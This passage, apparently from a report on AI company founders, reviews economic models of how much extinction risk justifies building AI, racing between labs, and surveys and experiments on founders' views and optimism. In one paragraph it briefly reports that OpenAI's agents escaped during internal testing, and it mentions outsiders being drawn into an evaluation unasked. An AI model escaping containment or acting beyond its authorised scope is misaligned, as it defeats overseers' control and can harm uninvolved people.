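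Jones points out that rich people should be less willing to take such gambles than poor people. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes ten times the average values a year of life at 69 years of her own consumption, and she should want to run the AI only if the danger is below about 0.14% a year. Tech leaders are much richer than that, so those who want to move fast can't be motivated by their own consumption unless they think the danger is tiny or value money in a very unusual way. They might care about poorer people's gains, or get an enjoyment from building and winning that doesn't fade as they get richer.

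### Longer lives

They might also hope to live longer. In a second version of Jones's model, society chooses once between using the AI and never using it. The AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately would raise this limit only to 7.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit at 10% growth rises to 29%. With a curvature of 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%. The limits rise this much because extra years of life don't lose value in the model the way extra dollars do, and extinction would take away years of life too.

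Amodei's 25% is far above 4.9% and a little below both of the higher limits. He expects AI to cure most major diseases, so on Jones's assumptions his decision to build it is consistent with his estimate of the risk. The match is only approximate, because going "really, really badly" needn't mean extinction, and doubling the human lifespan would be difficult for medicine to achieve. Jones's model also compares building AI now with never building it, so it could justify building AI without justifying hurry. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to let society pause while safety improves. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

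The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on longer lives even more heavily. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching increases life expectancy when:

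(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence extends the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18, and the limit drops to roughly 44%. Bostrom also counts only people alive today, and stresses that a full answer would need other considerations. Extinction would prevent all future generations, so anyone who gives them much weight should accept only a far lower risk.

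He then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. An early launch is often best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the danger is soon gone. A founder's confidence that engineers will solve alignment could therefore support either a short wait or none.

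In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most from the real system. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have taught little. But Bostrom assumes that all the AI's catastrophic risk comes at launch, so his pause would come too late for a system that escapes during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), which shows that he has engaged with this kind of model but not that he endorses it.

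Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. By both his reasoning and Jones's, a healthy billionaire has less reason to hurry than most people do.

### Waiting to learn about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be very harmful. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the industries using the technology when the harm appears cannot switch back. Each year without harm slightly lowers the probability that the technology is harmful, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. Society does best by starting with the industries where the damage would be smallest and adding the others as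 it becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more powerful technology can be a reason to go slower. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that when the long-run gains are very large, a few years' delay at the start loses only a small part of them. This is the opposite of the founder's inference that larger gains call for more haste. But the result depends on the damage being large. In industries where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth favours faster adoption.

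Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however many industries use the technology. They accept that early use might teach society something, which could justify trying the technology in a few industries first. Altman, in arguing for iterative deployment, assumes that society learns faster when the technology is used more widely. Waiting to learn is also useful only to someone who would act on bad news, so a leader who had already decided to treat small accidents as noise would gain nothing by waiting for them.

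### The part of the loss that a founder bears

In the same model, private firms adopt too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

Suppose a founder could release a model six months early, before her engineers have finished testing it. This would earn her company an extra $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of an accident costing $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so everyone else should want her to wait. But her company is worth $100 billion and can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and releasing early gains it $1 billion on average. She will release at any risk below 2%, but early release benefits everyone together only if the risk is below 0.4%.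 If the true risk is between those two figures, she will make a choice that is bad for the world even if she estimates the risk correctly. Overconfidence changes her decision only when the true risk is above 2%.

She can also be too cautious. If the early release gave the public $10 billion of benefits that she couldn't charge for, a risk of up to 2.4% would be worth taking for society as a whole, slightly more than she would accept.

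Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax equal to the expected damage that a firm ignores would correct its choice. In the first example, the tax would be $4 billion, and the founder would wait. Regulators rarely know the damage that precisely, so they also suggest delaying the most dangerous uses until the technology has proved fairly safe elsewhere. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues that in many situations, making companies pay after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand. That approach would not work well here, because the damage is five times what the company is worth.

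### What rivals change

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds competitors. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

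Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Cutting safety a little then raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if the team wins, which is less likely in a crowded race. More rivals therefore reduce the expected harm from a team's cut without reducing the advantage it gains. Every team settles on a safety level of M ÷ (e × n) or 1, whichever is smaller, where M is the highest possible capability, e is the teams' enmity and n is the number of teams.

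Better information usually makes things worse. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, whereas teams that know nothing all choose the same level. With an enmity of 1 and a highest capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
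| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They find that secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep to a safe pace, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival finds out. Their model has two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and self-interest can keep them to a safe pace.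 In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

The difference comes from whether developers can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, so each has a reason not to provoke the other. The second assumption is more realistic for AI companies, which adjust their plans all the time, and this strengthens the case for letting outsiders see their internal AI models.

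*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the idea that a worse catastrophe would frighten rivals into slowing down. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each company loses 1,000. First place is then worth 0 on average and second place −80. The gap would be 80 however terrible the disaster was, because the disaster is equally likely either way. If a company could cut the chance to 1% by holding back, second place would be worth 10 and holding back would be the better choice. A founder's decision therefore depends heavily on whether she thinks her own restraint would reduce the risk. If she is sure that others will build powerful AI anyway, she has little reason to slow down alone, however dangerous she thinks it is.

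Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could achieve. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. An accident at any lab ruins all three, but each considers only its own loss. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and the benefit is much smaller. If every lab published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common limit, though Gan notes that real open releases come late and also reach foreign rivals.

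These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project. Impatience and the losses that each lab ignores explain less than a tenth of the pull towards speed, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. But Gan sets the strength of that contest at whatever level makes the labs choose the assumed speed. If the labs' leaders thought racing was less dangerous, a weaker contest would be enough to make them go that fast, and if they put the risk below about 12%, they would do so without any contest. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20% spans that threshold, although he wasn't estimating quite the same thing. Some of what Gan attributes to competition could therefore be optimism about the risk.

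### Founder beliefs as assumptions in the models

Each belief in founder ideology has a rough counterpart in these models, and so does the wish that one's own company should win.

| Belief | Matching assumption | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for a huge market | AI brings very fast growth, and extra wealth keeps its value (low curvature) | Accept more risk |
| Trust a conviction that others reject | The yearly danger is lower than worried experts think | Run the AI for longer |
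| Don't let small early signals set the direction | Waiting teaches little that would change the plan | Adopt sooner |
| One's own company should win | High enmity | Take fewer precautions |

Believing in huge gains justifies less risk than the startup books would suggest. With a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model a bigger gain can be a reason to wait. A low estimate of the danger, or the hope of much longer lives, makes far more difference. Distrust of rivals is also more complicated than the table implies, because the racing model treats enmity and safety level as separate quantities. A founder who thinks a competitor would use AI badly has high enmity, while one who thinks the competitor is careless is worried about its safety level.

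The models can show when a leader's stated beliefs are inconsistent. For example, someone who put the risk of extinction at 25% and expected AI to bring wealth but not longer lives would need a nearly logarithmic utility function to justify going ahead. Different assumptions can lead to the same choice, though, so the models can't show why a leader holds a position. One leader may race because she thinks the danger is tiny, another because she hopes to live to 200, and a third because she owns shares and expects her rivals to race.

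Lab leaders' positions on a binding limit for all labs would help distinguish some who take the danger seriously from those who think it is negligible. In Gan's model, all three labs are better off under such a limit, but a leader who thinks the danger is negligible should still oppose it because she would see only drawbacks for her lab.

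## Surveys of founders and executives

The models show which beliefs would justify building AI fast, but finding out how many founders hold them takes a survey. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a survey of nearly 700 founders and chief executives of technology companies, though it covered politics in general and not AI. Their companies had together raised more than $19.6 billion. The question about Uber and flower prices comes from this study.

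The survey ran in the last week of February 2017. Broockman and colleagues drew a random sample of 8,499 people whom Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry, listed as founders or chief executives in 2013. They tested questions on some of them, preregistered their predictions, and then wrote to a separate group of 4,245. Of these, 691 replied, a response rate of 16%. Excluding those who were neither US citizens nor US residents left 603. The typical respondent was a millionaire who had founded and run a technology company with about 100 employees.

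For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties, most of them also millionaires, and 1,636 members of the public. Only 4.4% of the public sample, about 70 people, said they were millionaires, so comparisons with the millionaires in that sample are rough.

The founders who replied closely resembled the others in the database, except that founders whose companies had shut down were harder to reach. Weighting the answers to correct for this didn't change the results. But because the survey reached mostly founders whose companies had survived, it is a poor source on what founders conclude from failure.

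### Higher taxes, fewer rules

The founders leaned heavily towards the Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. They were liberal on most subjects:

- **Redistribution:** 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes.
- **Trade and immigration:** 87% thought free trade agreements were a good thing, and 56% wanted more immigration. As many as 44% said trade policy should put the wellbeing of people abroad ahead of that of Americans.
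- **Social issues:** 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% gun control and 79% a personal right to choose abortion.

Regulation was the exception. About 82% of the founders thought it was too hard to fire workers and wanted the government to make it easier, while most Democratic voters and donors wanted to make it harder. About 74% of the founders wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 33% of Democratic voters and 18% of Democratic donors. And 70% of the founders opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. On an index of such questions, the founders supported regulation less than Republican voters did and were close to Republican donors.

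Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to pick one of four combinations of views:

| Government should... | Tech founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and redistribute | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Not regulate tightly, but redistribute | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly, but not redistribute | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
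| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

The founders were the only group of adults in which a majority chose low regulation with redistribution. A smaller share of founders (24%) than of Democratic voters (44%) agreed that government should provide nothing beyond defence and police, although people often call founders libertarians.

Wealth alone doesn't explain this pattern, since the other millionaires answered differently. The differences also remained when Broockman and colleagues took account of education, age, sex and income, and when they compared people living in the same areas.

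### Uber and the florists

Founders may oppose regulation because it costs their industry money. To test this, Broockman and colleagues randomly asked each respondent about the fairness of either Uber's higher fares at busy times or florists' higher prices on a holiday. If founders merely wanted to defend the technology industry, those asked about Uber should have been more forgiving than those asked about florists.

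Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Only 43% of Democratic voters and 51% of Republican voters approved of Uber's pricing, and about six in ten voters in each party thought the florists were unfair.

This is good evidence that founders approve of market prices on principle, but weaker evidence about how much self-interest matters. Because 96% of founders approved of the florists' pricing, self-interest could have added at most four points in Uber's case. It could make much more difference on a question that splits founders, such as whether an AI company should delay a profitable model. Founders also set prices themselves, so they have some interest in the general principle even if they don't sell flowers.

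The principle also doesn't carry over easily to AI safety. A passenger who dislikes the fare can refuse the ride, but the people at Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Someone can support letting prices rise and still believe that companies shouldn't be free to endanger strangers.

A second experiment changed the wording of the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good." Some respondents saw "business", while others saw the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry. Founders agreed more strongly with the statement about technology than with the one about finance, by 0.78 points on a four-point scale. The gap was the same among Democratic donors, so it may not reflect founders' self-interest. Both groups may have trusted banks less than technology companies.

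Under the original wording, founders' average agreement that regulation in general does harm was 2.61, almost the same as Democratic voters' 2.58. Democratic donors agreed much less, at 1.67. This does not fit well with the claim that founders are especially hostile to regulation. They differed from Democratic voters mainly over specific rules, such as those on firing workers and on Uber.

Broockman and colleagues also asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in three areas of technology (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three older industries (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). They scored the answers 0 for an increase, 0.5 for no change and 1 for a decrease. Democratic voters and donors averaged 0.20 for the older industries and 0.25 for technology. Adding the published coefficients gives averages of about 0.28 and 0.35 for the founders.

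The founders again supported regulation less than Democrats did, by nearly the same margin whether or not the rules would apply to technology. But both of their averages are well below 0.5, so more of their answers called for increasing regulation than for reducing it, even for technology. Drones and self-driving cars had few rules in 2017, so some founders may have wanted basic ones. They may also have wanted clear national rules in place of many local ones, as Huang now does for AI. Self-driving cars are the closest topic to AI safety in the survey, and the founders as a group didn't oppose new rules on such products.

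### What students believed already

In March 2018, Broockman and colleagues put the same questions to Stanford undergraduates. Among computer science students, 57% chose low regulation with redistribution, compared with 60% of founders and 39% of biology students. The computer science students also judged Uber and the florists as the founders did. Some of them may have answered with the companies they hoped to run in mind.

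The computer science students' views on labour unions, however, were similar to those of other Democrats. Founders' dislike of unions may therefore come from the experience or interests they acquire as employers. A founder could hold one view about regulation out of conviction and another because of her situation, and a survey with questions only about "regulation" would not reveal this.

The study doesn't test selection by investors. Crunchbase records how much money companies have raised, so a researcher could compare the views of founders who raised a lot with those of founders who raised little. The survey also put founders and chief executives into one group, so it doesn't compare founders with hired executives, which would best isolate founder ideology. It measured attitudes to markets, but not whether respondents wanted to dominate a huge market, trusted convictions that others reject,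 or discounted early signals.

The survey also dates from early 2017, when Anthropic didn't exist and OpenAI was a small research laboratory. Several prominent tech leaders have since moved to the right, including Musk and Andreessen, who both backed Trump in 2024. The share of founders who would support a Democrat may therefore no longer be three-quarters. But the founders surveyed already held views on labour rules similar to those of Republican donors, so those who have since changed parties may not have changed their minds about regulation.

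### The words of tech billionaires

The very richest founders seldom answer surveys, so Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied their writing instead. The researchers started with the Forbes list of the 100 richest people in technology in 2017, of whom 94 were men. They collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts in English, and the same number from a random sample of American users. They also analysed the websites of 60 charitable foundations and 17 letters in which tech billionaires explained why they had promised to give away at least half their wealth.

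Their main method, known as "bag of words", counts how often certain words appear in a text and ignores grammar and context. To measure interest in merit, for example, Brockmann and colleagues counted words such as "deserve", "earn" and "excellent", which appeared in 4,633 of the billionaires' tweets and 2,267 of the other users' tweets. The billionaires also wrote about achievement roughly twice as often and described the future more positively.

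The list of merit words also included "great", "value", "edge" and "plus". A chief executive who tweets "great quarter" would add to the count without saying anything about who deserves to succeed. Comparing billionaires with ordinary users makes the problem worse, because people who run companies naturally tweet about business. The researchers report that the tech billionaires' tweets also differed systematically from those of other rich donors, which partly addresses this problem. But the tech billionaires were no more likely than other very rich people to promise to make the world a better place.

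The study's claim that tech billionaires deny a connection between money and democracy has weak support. In tweets, the correlation between words about money and words about democracy was 0.05 for ordinary users and 0.01 for the billionaires. Both are close to zero, so the two kinds of words were barely related in either group. Rarely mentioning money and democracy in the same tweet also isn't the same as denying that rich people influence politics.

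A computer could distinguish the billionaires' tweets from those of the other users with about 84% accuracy. Yet the topics the researchers had chosen, including merit, democracy and the future, accounted for only about 5% of the difference between the groups. Frequent mentions of company names such as Tesla and Airbnb may have made many of the billionaires' tweets easy to identify. The study shows that tech billionaires have a recognisable, optimistic way of talking. It doesn't show whether they expect to get the future they describe, or how much risk they would take for it.

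### Polls of chief executives about AI

Several polls have asked business leaders about AI, though few of them build it. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at the Yale School of Management, regularly polls the chief executives who attend his events. In June 2023, 119 of them answered a question about whether AI could destroy humanity. Fortune (2023) reported that 8% thought it could do so within five years and another 34% within ten, while 58% said it could never happen and they were not worried. The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola and, according to the CNN reporter Egan, those of Xerox and Zoom.

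As Fortune describes the options, an executive who thought AI might become that dangerous in 30 years had no suitable answer. The question was also about what AI has the potential to do, so people who put the chance at 1% or at 50% could all have said yes, though in Jones's model they would make very different decisions.

Sonnenfeld held another closed forum in Washington in September 2026, the week after Amodei's essay. Trump had just written that AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" was a hoax, as The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reported. In a quick anonymous poll, 93% of the executives said Trump was wrong to dismiss the danger, and 88% wanted him to raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with Beijing, though about three-quarters expected that he wouldn't push for shared limits. These figures come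 from jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian article that is based partly on Wall Street Journal reporting and gives the attendance only as dozens.

The 42% and 93% results, three years apart, are not comparable measures of fear of extinction. Trump's statement was so broad that an executive worried only about hacking could reject it, and the audiences were different.

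The answer about China is more informative because it conflicts with the argument that it is too risky for America to discuss limits with its rival. But many of the executives ran companies, such as the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning, that don't sell frontier models and would lose little if the companies that do had to slow down. Financial interest would therefore lead them to the same answer as honest worry.

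Many of these executives also avoided speaking publicly because they feared a clash with the administration. If leaders of AI companies feel the same pressure, their public statements may understate their support for limits. An anonymous poll avoids this problem, but it can't correct for who attended. Sonnenfeld's polls cover people who accepted an invitation, and nobody has published a response rate for the ones on AI. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) reports that 70 executives answered questions about White House policy at an event in September 2025.

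Executives can be quite willing to regulate industries other than their own. At an earlier online forum with 200 chief executives of large companies in the audience, 85% of those who voted endorsed a statement calling for stricter government rules for social media, according to Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation*. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, so a neutral question might have produced a lower figure. Asking the same executives about equally strict rules for their own companies would better test whether they support regulation on principle.

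Larger surveys of executives mostly concern the use of AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 1,732 executives in October and November 2025, including 771 chief executives. *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* reports that about 30% of the chief executives named AI as a social or technological risk to their own business in 2026. The figure was 38% in the United States, according to The Conference Board's *Survey* (2026). Their concerns included poor returns and a shortage of skills. An executive could have these concerns because AI is moving too fast or because her own company is adopting it too slowly.

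Two other polls suggest that executives feel pressured. Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 61% of chief executives said their boards were rushing into AI. In a survey by Dataiku, which sells AI software, 80% felt their jobs were at risk if they couldn't show clear results from AI that year. This fits the situational explanation, since an executive under that pressure may hurry regardless of her beliefs. But the pressure is to use AI, and a board that wants its company to adopt today's models may not care how soon new ones arrive.

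### Researchers, the public and AI founders

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about risk more precisely. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The similarity between that range and the 42% from Yale is coincidental, because the researchers were asked for probabilities and had no ten-year limit.

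In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts whether they worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI or too much. About 58% of the adults and 56% of the experts said too little. The 79% of founders who opposed tight regulation in 2017, with or without redistribution, were asked about business in general, so these figures don't show whether founders disagree with the public about AI.

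None of these polls was designed to sample founders of AI companies. The claim that AI founders want more speed, fewer rules or more risk than other people therefore rests on statements by famous individuals and older surveys about other subjects. Researchers could test it directly by asking founders and hired executives at similar AI companies Pew's question and Grace's, along with how much early bad news should change a plan. If 60% of founders and 50% of hired executives opposed a particular law, researchers would need about 390 responses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the response rate that Broockman and colleagues achieved, they would have to contact about 2,400 people in each group.

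There are enough AI startups to survey their founders, but too few frontier companies to do the same. Perhaps a dozen exist worldwide, so even an anonymous answer might be easy to trace, and one refusal would leave a large gap. Refusals are also likely. Brockmann and colleagues approached all 100 billionaires on their list and got one face-to-face interview.

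## Experiments and company data on founders' optimism and use of feedback

No survey has measured how founders of AI companies respond to early bad news, but researchers have studied confidence and persistence in other entrepreneurs since the 1980s. Their results help show whether founders are more optimistic than other people and whether they benefit from ignoring discouraging feedback.

### The odds that owners gave themselves

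*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had become small-business owners, typically about a year earlier. Each owner estimated the chances out of 10 that their own business would succeed, and then the chances for any business like theirs. On average they gave their own business 8.1 and similar businesses 5.9. A third thought their own success was certain, and only 5% thought their chances were worse than those of similar businesses.

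If these owners were typical, the two averages can't both be right, because the similar businesses they rated included one another's. They may have been somewhat better than typical, since firms that failed in their first months had already dropped out. But their optimism was almost unrelated to their prospects. Education, experience, starting capital and six other factors together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds they gave themselves.

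Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it. If so, starting a company may produce the optimism rather than result from it. The survey can't show which came first because it included nobody who had decided against starting or buying a business. The article also doesn't report which owners succeeded, though the researchers planned to track the firms for two more years.

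Almost half of the businesses were in retail, and the survey took place 27 years before Thiel's Stanford course. These owners didn't need Silicon Valley's doctrine to believe they would beat the odds, so a tech founder's confidence is weak evidence that it came from startup culture.

### Betting on one's own skill

In "Overconfidence and Excess Entry" (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overconfidence draws too many people into a market. Each player started with $10 and learned how many places the market had. The players then decided at the same time whether to enter. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the number of places, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With four places, nine entrants would make no money as a group, because the top four would win $50 in total and the other five would lose $50.

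The ranking was random in half of the rounds and depended on players' scores on puzzles or a quiz in the other half. Since everyone played both kinds of round, a general taste for gambling couldn't explain a difference between them. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Entry was highest among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, perhaps because they forgot that the other volunteers also expected to do well.

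Six of the eight sessions in the original experiment included only men. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment in New Zealand, with 59 men and 59 women, that didn't reproduce the main result. Players who had volunteered for a contest of skill entered less often, mainly because the women among them stayed out more. The women's choice was sensible, since they did worse than the men on a quiz about sports and current events. A second experiment, which used addition problems, found no effect of skill or volunteering on entry. The original finding may therefore depend on who plays and what the contest is, so it is weak evidence about founders.

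Grieco and Hogarth also dispute the explanation. They argue that people like uncertain bets when the uncertainty is about their own competence, even if they don't overrate themselves. Their experiment supported this.

### Founders, managers and employees

Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, compared 910 Dutch entrepreneurs with 397 managers and 981 employees. In an online experiment with cash prizes, participants first worked through three lists of ten choices and then rated their own willingness to take risks. The lists offered these choices:

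- **Known odds:** a 50% chance of €300, or a certain sum that rose from €25 to €250.
- **Possible loss:** a coin toss that could win €6 or lose between €1 and €10, or no bet at all.
- **Unknown odds:** a draw from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, or a larger prize for a draw from an urn with an unknown mix.

The table gives the average number of cautious choices out of ten. The first row is the self-rating, reversed so that a higher number also means more caution.

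| Measure of caution | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 3.10 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| Known odds | 5.03 | 5.17 | 5.78 |
| Possible loss | 4.77 | 5.08 | 5.29 |
| Unknown odds | 5.88 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

Entrepreneurs described themselves as much bolder than managers did. But with prizes at stake, the two groups differed reliably only when they could lose money, and the difference was small. On average, entrepreneurs accepted a coin toss with a possible loss of up to about €5.20, and managers up to about €4.90. A second experiment, which compared the prices at which people would buy and sell a bread tray, also found that entrepreneurs minded losses least.

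Only 6% to 12% of the people invited took part, and few received a prize. The entrepreneurs included people who had bought or inherited a firm, and 17% had no employees. Owners of incorporated companies, who are probably more like startup founders, were also more willing than managers to gamble at known odds. Koudstaal and colleagues can't say whether people who mind losses less become entrepreneurs or running a business makes them that way.

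Together with the 1985 survey, these results suggest that founders take ordinary gambles much as managers do but rate their own ventures very highly. Such a founder could accept a dangerous project without liking danger, because she thinks her own team can manage it.

### Founders and hired chief executives

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders with hired executives running similar large American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 2008 to 2012. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in earnings calls, and their earnings forecasts were more often too high. They were also slower to exercise their stock options.

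An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price. Once the market price is well above that, a cautious executive will usually buy the shares and sell them, because her job and much of her wealth already depend on the company. An executive who keeps the option seems to expect the shares to rise further.

Each measure could reflect something other than optimism. Founders may talk more cheerfully because they are better at selling, and a very rich founder may feel no hurry to cash in her options. The forecasts are the best evidence because they can be checked against the company's actual earnings to see whether they were too high. But the founders in the sample had all kept their jobs while their companies grew very large, so they may not be typical of founders.

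*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, based on a survey of Chinese chief executives, also found that companies run by their founders took more risks. It attributes this to the founders' overconfidence and reports that the difference was smaller when the chief executive was younger. Research that Lee and colleagues cite found that large American companies led by their founders spent 22% more on research and development and 38% more on capital investment than others.

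These studies are the strongest evidence so far that founders and hired executives differ as we would expect from founder ideology. But they measure people's optimism about their own companies, which is weak evidence of how dangerous a founder thinks the technology is. Amodei, for example, trusts Anthropic to build AI but still fears that AI could go really badly.

### Inventors who were told to stop

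In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), Thomas Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza studied independent inventors who had asked a Canadian agency to evaluate their ideas. Of those the agency advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on the invention and 51% kept spending time on it.

The three researchers distinguish optimism, the expectation that things will turn out well, from overconfidence in one's own judgement. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the bad news, while overconfidence made no difference to spending. People who had spent more before the news also spent more after it, although they could not recover the earlier money either way. In a thesis on the same subject, Adomdza (2004) found that the more time inventors had put into an idea, the more they discounted the advice.

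In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that only five of the 411 projects with the agency's lowest grade reached the market, and none succeeded. So few got that far partly because many inventors took the agency's advice and stopped. Those who persisted after a very bad grade about doubled their losses, on average.

Thiel could point out that 411 projects are too few to rule out a very rare success. If 0.7% of such projects would succeed, a sample of this size would still contain no successes about 6% of the time. At that rate, backing them all would make sense if a success returned more than 143 times the stake. Few inventions of this kind return close to that much, though a successful AI company might.

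According to research described in the University of Miami's *Why some innovators persist and others quit* (2025), whether people developing new ideas at work carry on often depends more on their colleagues' emotional support than on the idea. A founder chooses most of her colleagues and can hire people who believe in her idea, so her persistence may partly reflect those choices.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

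Studies of inventors can't show what would have happened if the same people had responded to feedback differently. That requires an experiment. In "A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making" (2020), the management scholars Arnaldo Camuffo, Alessandro Cordova, Alfonso Gambardella and Chiara Spina describe one they ran with 116 Italian startups.

All the founders took ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. A randomly chosen half also learned to work like scientists. They wrote down a theory of why customers would want the product, turned it into hypotheses that could prove false, tested them and used the results to decide what to do. The others interpreted feedback as they saw fit. Camuffo and his colleagues then followed all the startups for about a year.

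Founders with the scientific training switched ideas more often and earned more revenue, but they weren't more likely to quit. In *Think Again* (2021), the psychologist Adam Grant gives average revenues of more than $12,000 for the trained group and less than $300 for the other group. Each group had about 58 startups, so the trained founders earned roughly $700,000 in total, and one or two successful companies could account for most of the difference.

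A larger study in 2024, by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms. This time the training made founders more likely to abandon an idea. Trained founders also tended to make one or two big changes of direction, rather than none or many. The different result on quitting is a reason to be cautious about small trials, but both studies suggest that founders do better when they decide in advance what would count against their plan.

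The trials don't quite test Thiel's view, because both groups had learned to seek feedback. The scientific method taught in them resembles definite optimism in starting from a specific theory of what will work, but it also requires the founder to look for evidence that the theory is wrong. An AI company that followed this method would state, before training a model, which test results would make it stop.

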